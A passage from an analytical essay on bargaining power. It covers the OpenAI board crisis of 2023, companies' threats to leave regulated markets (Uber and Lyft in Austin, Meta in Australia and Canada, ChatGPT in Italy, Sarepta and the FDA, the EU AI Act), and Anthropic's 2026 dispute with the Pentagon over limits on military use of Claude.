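The directors also looked for someone else to run the company. Sutskever described a proposal, most likely made on the Saturday, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, former OpenAI employees who run Anthropic. They were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. In a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s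 Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied having made the call happen and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Both say the call took place. Even a successful merger would not have made the existing staff willing to work for the new managers.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that the company had estimated that absorbing the whole team would cost about $25 billion.

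The board also spent the weekend negotiating. In a text to Murati, Altman complained that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". On Sunday they refused to reinstate him. The board said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision" and cited Altman's lack of transparency, still without giving an example. The directors replaced Murati, who had tried to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

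Murati's private messages to Altman suggest that the board was resolute. When he asked around 2:30 on Monday morning whether things were going well or badly, she answered "Directionally very bad". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that Altman also asked whether to send the board a letter from employees. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", since the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). These were her impressions, sent to the man the directors had dismissed, but she had just heard them explain why he couldn't return.

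### The letter and the settlement

The letter went out on Monday. Its signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, writing publicly that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Venture capitalists who had invested in OpenAI backed the staff's demands. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still refused to resign.

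On Tuesday the argument shifted to who would sit on the new board. Altman consulted Nadella and Scott about possible directors, and Scott rejected one with a "Strong strong no". Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo and two newcomers: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Taylor would oversee an investigation into the dismissal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it too risky to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman was prepared to accept it, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

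OpenAI announced the agreement late that night in California, early on Wednesday 22 November on the east coast. The staff won most of what they had asked for in their letter, whose text appears in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

| The staff's demand | The settlement |
|---|---|
| All the directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo stayed |
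| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd | Taylor and Summers joined, and Hurd did not |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both returned to the company, but neither got his board seat back at first |

Microsoft gained an observer on the board, without a vote.

### What the directors got in return

The directors prevented Altman from winning outright. He returned without a board seat and had to face an investigation, which meant that someone would examine the original complaints. D'Angelo, one of the directors who had removed him, stayed on, so the new board had one member who had heard those complaints.

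Both gains proved modest. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion and described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for hurrying, giving key stakeholders no notice, making no full inquiry and not letting Altman respond. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat less than four months after he had lost it. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI kept the report itself private.

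The investigation's independence is open to question. Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and Altman had proposed both of them during the crisis. McCauley testified that she doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, partly because Altman had suggested him as a director months earlier. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

D'Angelo remained on the enlarged board, and the company introduced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The settlement preserved some oversight of Altman, but two of the directors who had pressed for more oversight lost their seats as a result.

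### Whether the staff would really have left

The employees' threat to leave was never tested. Altman told employees on 29 November that the company hadn't lost any of them, and the three researchers who resigned on the first day had come back. Signing the letter was easier than leaving, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees would have left.

Microsoft's offer made leaving much less frightening for most of the staff. They would have kept their income and worked for the same boss, alongside most of the same colleagues. They might also have continued the same research. That was possible because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology other than artificial general intelligence, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear".

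The weak point in the staff's threat to move to Microsoft was the OpenAI equity they would forfeit by leaving. Microsoft estimated that hiring them would cost $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee on average, including matching that equity. But the staff's letter mentioned only a promise of jobs. If Microsoft had refused to pay for the shares, many signatories might have stayed.

Employees were also waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. This gave them a strong reason to want him back but less reason to resign, since anyone who left might have lost the chance to sell. The sale therefore probably explains the number of signatures better than the credibility of their threat to resign. It is impossible to say how many people signed for the money, out of loyalty, or because they thought the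 board incompetent.

Employees had begun promising to resign, and the board was already discussing Altman's return, when Nadella announced Microsoft's offer. Many employees could have found work elsewhere, and Nadella was afraid that they would. He called a mass departure to competitors "the worst outcome". Microsoft's promise to hire everybody let them leave together, whereas leaving for different companies would have broken up the team and left each engineer wondering what the others would do.

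Microsoft's position as an investor also mattered. It couldn't vote the directors out, and a threat to stop supplying money or computing power would have damaged its own investment. Hiring OpenAI's staff, as it offered to do, would have hurt the nonprofit while preserving much of what Microsoft had paid for. The governance structure did not protect against this, because it limited what investors could do inside OpenAI but not whom they could hire.

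### What holding out could still have achieved

The possible move to Microsoft also weakened the board's position because the directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop him from working elsewhere in the industry. If their main aim was to keep him from controlling the technology, a mass departure would have worked against it by putting him in charge of largely the same people at a company whose directors answered to shareholders. The nonprofit would have kept its independence but lost most of what it was supposed to oversee.

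Suppose the directors thought that Altman and his team would be 25% more dangerous at Microsoft than at OpenAI. If they cared only about that danger, and holding out would have removed it entirely unless the team moved, they should have held out only if the chance of a move was below 80%. If the settlement terms, D'Angelo's seat and the investigation, made Altman's return 20% less dangerous, that threshold fell to 64%. With 97% of the staff threatening to leave, most directors would have put the chance above 64%, even after allowing generously for bluffing.

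If Murati was right on Monday morning that the directors didn't care whether everyone quit, the staff letter shouldn't have moved them, yet they gave in two days later. She may have misread them, or they may have been bluffing. But directors who could accept the end of OpenAI might still have objected to recreating it inside Microsoft. This is an inference about D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Only Sutskever has clearly explained his change of mind under oath: "I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

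### A divided board

Sutskever had written the case against Altman, so his defection looks decisive at first. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, according to Heath, but testified that he hadn't been concerned about losing them.

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had a majority, and they kept refusing through Monday. But his switch weakened others' expectation that they would hold out. Murati told Scott on Monday morning that they were "close to having the board resign", and when he asked whether it was real this time, she pointed to Sutskever's signature. In the models of reputation, one sign of flexibility encourages opponents to wait for more. Sutskever was also the only remaining director who worked at the company, so once he sided with the staff, no one on the board could explain its decision to them as a colleague.

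The board had shown signs of division before that. On Sunday, according to Altman, D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new board while they publicly stood by their decision. The directors had agreed to remove Altman but had not settled how much they would sacrifice to keep him out. Sutskever considered the company's collapse unacceptable, while Toner, if he remembered her correctly, thought it could be consistent with the mission. A board this divided is vulnerable to a threat that frightens only some of its members, and it would have been better to discover the disagreement before the announcement.

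### Silence and the missing successor

Nadella told the jury that he never received "a specific answer" about why the board had fired Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was*. He called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The staff's letter also complained that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, promised to investigate a process that he said had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS.

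The directors had a 52-page memo of allegations but didn't use it, partly because it would have been difficult to defend in public. Much of it rested on what Murati had told Sutskever. He hadn't checked her accounts with several of the people involved, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Altman could have contested each incident, and some of the witnesses might have sided with him.

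Murati could have solved this problem. She had first-hand knowledge, the staff respected her, and she was their interim chief executive. But Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the decision. Toner, quoted by Field, said Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow" and didn't realise that she herself was the wind. The board's silence about its reasons and its lack of a prepared successor were largely the same failure, because Murati was both its best witness and its chosen leader, and it hadn't made sure she would support it in either role.

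Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and Murati had her own reasons. Murati apparently told the directors that she wouldn't serve unless they could legitimise the decision, but they were counting on her to do that. She described her complaints about Altman as "completely management related", so she may never have meant them as grounds for dismissal. According to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she supported his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. She was in a poor position to prevent that because she'd had less than a day's notice.

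The directors had some reason to act quickly and in secret. Altman and Brockman had proposed removing D'Angelo from the board earlier that year, and the directors believed Altman was also trying to remove Toner. If one of them had left and an ally of Altman's had taken the seat, the board would have split three to three. Consulting Microsoft or the senior staff might have given Altman time to arrange this. But surprise only helped the directors win the vote. To keep the decision in force, they needed other people's cooperation, and secrecy had prevented them from finding out whether they would get it.

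A fuller explanation might not have been enough, because many employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return and some would have supported him whatever the board published. But it could still have reduced the number who sided with him. If a third of the staff had stayed neutral, Microsoft would have been offering to hire only a faction of the staff, and the board would have had people to help keep the company running.

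### Attrition or early collapse

The dispute lasted about four and a half days, including a weekend, so losses had little time to build up the way they do in a war of attrition. The few people who had resigned soon returned, and Altman said the company hadn't lost a single customer. The three independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they weren't losing money either. The board conceded to avoid a large, imminent loss.

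That makes it closer to a collapse at the outset, although the board didn't give in at the first threat. It publicly refused on Sunday, hired a new chief executive and held out for two more days. The directors probably didn't know how weak they were. WilmerHale found that they hadn't anticipated destabilising the company, and Sutskever's testimony is consistent with that. A less likely reading is that they were imitating a committed board, as flexible players do in Abreu and Gul's model, and dropped the pretence when it failed.

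The letter corrected that mistake unusually fast. An employer in the 1880s had to wait weeks to learn how determined its workers were, because the only reliable evidence was how long they stayed on strike. OpenAI's directors saw the signatures grow from a majority of the staff to nearly all of it within a day. By waiting longer, they could have learned only how many signatories were bluffing, and only by letting the rest leave.

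The threat of a joint move to Microsoft is the best supported of the competing explanations, because it made leaving feasible for the staff and defeated the board's purpose in holding out. The missing successor and the board's silence are the next best supported, since they help explain why almost nobody inside the company took the board's side. Sutskever's defection probably shortened the standoff. The share sale is a plausible motive for signing, but it has the least direct evidence. A better-prepared board might still have lost, because even with Murati's support and a published list of reasons, it would have needed enough engineers to turn down Microsoft's offer.

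## Companies that threaten to leave a regulator's market

OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had jobs for them. A company that threatens to leave a city or country can't take its customers along. It loses their revenue while it is away and may lose them permanently to a rival. If the regulator holds firm, it faces anger from people who miss the service, and they may blame the rule more than the company.

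Suppose a company makes $10 million a year in profit in a city, and a new safety rule there would cost the company $2 million a year. If it had to choose permanently between complying and leaving, it would comply, so a threat to leave for good isn't credible. The threat becomes credible if complying would lead 20 other cities to adopt the rule, each costing the company another $1 million a year. Complying would then cost $22 million a year, more than the $10 million the company would lose by leaving.

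Even without other cities to worry about, the company might leave for a while in the hope of getting the rule dropped. A year away would cost it $8 million, which is the lost profit minus the compliance cost it avoids. If the rule would otherwise last another ten years, getting rid of it would save $20 million, so leaving is worthwhile if it has more than a 40% chance of working. The company could succeed by persuading either the regulator or anyone with the power to overrule the regulator.

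### Uber and Lyft in Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, passed an ordinance that required ride-hailing companies to check their drivers' fingerprints. According to Community Impact (2017), the city expected 99% of each company's drivers to comply. Supporters thought fingerprints were the best way to find drivers with criminal records. Uber and Lyft argued that their own background checks were good enough.

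Uber and Lyft had more than Austin at stake because other large cities were having similar debates. They spent about $9 million on a campaign for looser rules, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reports. On 7 May 2016, 56% of voters rejected their proposal, and two days later both companies stopped operating in the city, according to Orrick's *There’s No Longer an “App for That” in Austin*. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, put the number of drivers without work at about 10,000 in *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working* (2016).

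Smaller services moved into Austin as substitutes, including a new nonprofit called RideAustin. Over the next year the city fingerprinted 9,728 drivers, according to the Austin Chamber's *Uber and Lyft back in Austin*, though this figure includes taxi and limousine drivers. Some riders instead found drivers through Facebook groups that made no background checks, so the companies' departure may have made some journeys less safe.

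The council held its position for more than a year while the companies lobbied the Texas legislature, which passed a law replacing the city's rules with statewide ones. The companies returned on 29 May 2017, the day Governor Greg Abbott signed the law, according to The Daily Texan's *Uber and Lyft resume operations in Austin* (2017). They still had to run background checks, but fingerprinting became optional. The city lost its authority over ride-hailing drivers and the fees that came with it. Texas joined 40 other states that regulated ride-hailing at some level, according to Reason (2017), so going to a state legislature was not new.

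A regulator should take an exit threat more seriously when the leading companies make it together. Lyft left Houston in November 2014 over a fingerprinting rule similar to Austin's, but Uber stayed, according to The Texas Tribune. Uber could then pick up Lyft's customers. In Austin both left, so neither had to fear losing customers to its main competitor.

### Meta's news blocks in Australia and Canada

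Meta's disputes with Australia and Canada were about paying publishers, not safety, but they are useful because the company carried out much the same threat against two governments. In both countries it removed only news and kept the rest of Facebook running, which cost it much less than leaving would have.

Australia's bill would have made Facebook and Google negotiate payments with news publishers, and let an arbitrator decide if they couldn't agree. On 18 February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia. It also took down pages belonging to health departments and emergency services, which it called a mistake. Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill. Before applying the bill's code to a platform, the treasurer would have to consider the platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice. Facebook restored news within days and signed deals with publishers.

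Parliament passed the code and publishers got money, so both sides could claim a success. But Facebook never came under the code's binding provisions, even after Meta announced in 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals with publishers.

Google had also threatened Australia, saying it would withdraw its search engine. Microsoft publicly offered Bing as a replacement, and Google signed deals with publishers instead of leaving.

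Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news there on 1 August. GZERO Media's *Meta makes good on news blackout threat* reported that Google was threatening to do the same. Google then agreed to pay Canadian publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year in return for an exemption. The two companies probably chose differently because a search engine that can't link to news is much less useful, whereas Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds.

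Meta's news block in Canada was still in place in November 2026 (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*). Canadian publishers have lost a way of reaching readers in a country where about a third of people get news from social media (Policy Options, 2026). Many have since turned to YouTube and TikTok. *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from the trade union Unifor, says that 142 local news outlets have closed in five years, but some of those closures came before the block and others may be unrelated to it.

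Ottawa long refused to change the Online News Act, and in January 2026 it still had "no intention" of doing so (Osman and Patriquin, 2026, *Ottawa won’t change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*). But it was open to a deal, and the United States had by then identified the law as a trade irritant (Global News, *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news*). Meta told a parliamentary committee that its condition was an exemption from having to compensate publishers (The Logic, *New federal government seems more open to changing the Online News Act*).

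Canada and Meta may have been close to a deal before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August, according to a Politico report that was based on one unnamed official and relayed in BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, and Canada would have exempted it from the Online News Act. The blog post *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026) points out that Meta was already planning to seek such deals to supply its AI products with news, and could choose which publishers to pay.

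Meta's head of public policy in Canada said in November that renewed trade talks would "very likely" settle the dispute over the Online News Act. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) suspects that this statement was itself a pressure tactic. Heer also notes that Canada gave up its digital services tax in 2025, which gives Meta a reason to expect another concession. A parliamentary committee has advised the government to uphold the Act in trade negotiations, and on 2 December Unifor asked the culture minister to reject any deal without fair compensation. By early December, more than three years after Meta began blocking news in Canada, there was still no agreement.

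### When the regulator wants the product withdrawn

A threat to withdraw a product has little effect on a regulator that wants it off the market. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, which also showed them what it would be like to lose access to ChatGPT.

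Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but a minister can't overrule the Garante. In April the Garante published a list of conditions. OpenAI explained how it used personal data, let people object to that use and asked users to confirm their age. The Garante accepted these steps, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured part of the harm to Italy by comparing the hourly output of programmers there with that of programmers in other European countries. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The use of tools to bypass the block also rose in Italy. The harm to the public was therefore short-lived, partly because people could get around the ban.

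OpenAI had little to gain by staying away. The Garante's conditions were easy to meet, and the same privacy law applied throughout the EU, so leaving Italy wouldn't have freed it from the underlying objections.

Sarepta makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. On 18 July 2025 the FDA, the US drug regulator, asked Sarepta to stop all shipments after three patients who had received Elevidys or a related experimental therapy died, apparently of liver failure. Sarepta had already stopped supplying patients who couldn't walk, but it refused to stop supplying those who could. It argued that there was no new safety information about patients who could walk, and the next day it told patients, families and doctors that the choice of treatment "should remain with" them (Sarepta, 2025).

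The FDA had only made a request, but it had other ways to apply pressure. That same day it suspended Sarepta's trials of related therapies and revoked a designation for the technology behind them. On 21 July the company agreed to pause shipments while it answered the agency's questions and worked to update the drug's label. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that Sarepta cited the need for a good working relationship with the regulator. A company with several products under review can't fight the regulator over one without putting the others at risk.

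The FDA succeeded only in part. Investigators concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys, and by 30 July Sarepta had resumed shipments to patients who could walk, on the FDA's recommendation (AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025)), while other patients still had to wait.

The dispute also hurt the regulator. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) describes how the pause unsettled families. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the FDA at the end of July after conservative commentators attacked him, partly over Sarepta, though he returned within two weeks.

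### Altman's remark about leaving the EU

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act was closer to what Schelling called a warning, because a company that can't comply has to stop operating there. It was weak as a threat, because OpenAI would have given up one of the world's richest markets to competitors over a law whose final wording nobody knew. OpenAI was also lobbying against automatically classifying general-purpose models as high-risk, and the final Act didn't classify them that way. The lobbying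 probably helped OpenAI more than the talk of leaving did.

### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The Act came into force in August 2024, with later start dates for most of its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of those dates, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council adopted the change in 2026. This was the Act's first formal amendment, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules on high-risk systems would have started to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

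| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

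In July 2025, 46 executives, including those of Airbus and the AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The European Commission's spokesman answered that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period" (IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

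The American government wanted looser rules too. President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose regulations discriminated against American technology, according to The Express Tribune's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure*. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reports that EU officials were wary of provoking him into a trade war or into cutting off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. Meta and other companies also warned that Europe might lose access to the most advanced services.

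But the EU wasn't ready to apply the high-risk rules. The Act relies on technical standards, which tell companies how to test a system or manage its risks. A company that follows them can presume that it complies. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) shows that the standards bodies were originally due to finish in April 2025. The Commission moved their deadline to August 2026, when the rules were due to start, but the bodies still expected to deliver the first standards only in the second half of that year. Euronews (2025) reported the delay in April 2025, before the executives wrote their letter.

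The standards bodies later took emergency measures, including forming a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). Many member states were also late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Some governments had their own reasons to ask for more time. Poland suggested a pause in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. According to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission said in June that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools weren't ready. Its flat refusal in July was therefore the exception. The amendment was also part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from chemicals to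 farming.

These causes can be separated a little, because the executives asked for a pause on two sets of rules and got it on only one. The rules for general-purpose models, for which the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, started on time. The rules for high-risk systems had no finished standards and started late. Company pressure therefore doesn't seem to have been enough without a practical reason for delay.

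The amendment also made changes that late standards don't explain. It took machinery out of the Act's direct scope and weakened companies' duty to train their staff in using AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that critics think Europe gave in to big technology companies, and the critics have a better case on these changes than on the postponement. Some postponement was likely even without the lobbying, but the lobbying probably made the amendment broader.

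The legislators were firmer than the Commission about when the high-risk rules would start. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start to the availability of standards, with fixed dates only as a backstop. This might have rewarded companies for working slowly, since their experts help write the standards. The final law sets fixed dates and also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

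### Which regulators could hold

| Dispute | What the company did | For how long | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2016–17 | Uber and Lyft left | Just over a year | The state overrode the city |
| Australia, 2021 | Facebook blocked news | About a week | Both |
| Canada, since 2023 | Meta blocked news | More than three years so far | Neither yet |
| Italy, 2023 | OpenAI shut out users after an order | Four weeks | Mostly OpenAI |
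| EU, 2023 | Altman spoke of leaving | Two days | Altman |
| FDA, 2025 | Sarepta refused to halt shipments | Three days | Sarepta, then partly the FDA |

Leaving a large market is expensive, so there is good reason to doubt any threat to abandon the EU altogether. Companies can still withhold single products, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to offer the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images. Regulators of large markets should expect partial withdrawals like this, which cost the company less and so are more credible as threats. But market size can't be decisive, because the much smaller city of Austin held out for over a year, while Australia, with about 26 million people, offered amendments in five days.

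The availability of substitutes may explain more of that difference. Austin soon had other ride-hailing services, and Bing made Google's threat to Australia less frightening. Australian publishers had no such quick replacement for Facebook. In Canada, the lack of a full substitute for Facebook hurts publishers more than the government, which may be partly why the government has been able to wait.

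Substitutes helped Austin's council outlast the companies in the city, but the Texas legislature overruled it. The Garante had no such authority above it, and the rest of the EU had the same privacy law. Canada's parliament has no domestic superior either, yet Meta may get its exemption through Washington, because Canada wants a trade agreement far more than it wants Meta's payments. A foreign government can free a company from a rule, as the Texas legislature did for Uber and Lyft, if it controls something the regulator's government needs.

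An American state that regulates AI would be in Austin's position if Congress passed a weaker national law. A regulator could prepare for this by seeking the support of the government above it before a rule takes effect, when companies can't yet point to angry customers. It could also adopt the same rule as other jurisdictions, so that a company gains less by leaving any one of them. And it should finish its guidance on time, because a company has a much stronger argument for delay when nobody can yet say what compliance requires.

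Nobody appears to have systematically counted exit threats and their outcomes, and these cases are too few and too selected to give a success rate. They are all well known, and in two of them the company wasn't threatening to leave. As with strikes, a list of public disputes also leaves out any rule that a regulator quietly dropped after a private warning. The outcome of a case can depend on when someone assesses it. In April 2017, for example, Austin would have counted as a regulator that had held firm.

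## A government against a company's limits on use: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

Uber, Meta and OpenAI put pressure on governments by leaving a market or talking about leaving. In 2026 the US government made the threats, and Anthropic had to decide whether to hold its position. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the company to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's leadership refused and has kept both limits. The department didn't accept them, and by the autumn it had moved nearly all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

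### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those limits in force, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest record of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

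In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would now break a rule that applied to every AI supplier.

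Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no other vendor had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole federal government and the military's partners, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

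Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred any company that does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

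### The case for each side

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude couldn't yet do this work dependably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that a promise to obey the law would therefore give Americans too little protection.

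The department argued that the military, not a supplier, must decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a company for permission. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department could call them to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

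The department's principle is reasonable, but a supplier may also decline to sell a product for work it thinks the product will do badly. Lin found that the limits existed only on paper. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model it had already delivered. This addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, but not the fear that a later version might refuse tasks the department needed. Michael himself moved from the first fear to the second within a week in March.

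### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing military procurement during a war, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

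| | Section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the department must fear | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Includes manipulation that denies the use of a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in section 3252. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that conclusion but read the newer law as not requiring a bad motive, because its test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority counted this as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", covers only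 subversive and deceptive acts.

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." The D.C. Circuit majority found instead that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. The courts may have differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin also had to rule on the president's order and the ban on unrelated business, which look much more like punishment than a decision about the department's own systems does.

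The courts also differed on procedure. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing before acting, while the D.C. Circuit held that a hearing afterwards was enough.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal against the March injunction in California was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

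### What Anthropic lost and gained

The military contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Its full $200 million would have covered only about one day of the payments Anthropic now owes under its existing contracts. It isn't clear how much of the $200 million Anthropic lost. Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts in March, but government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended.

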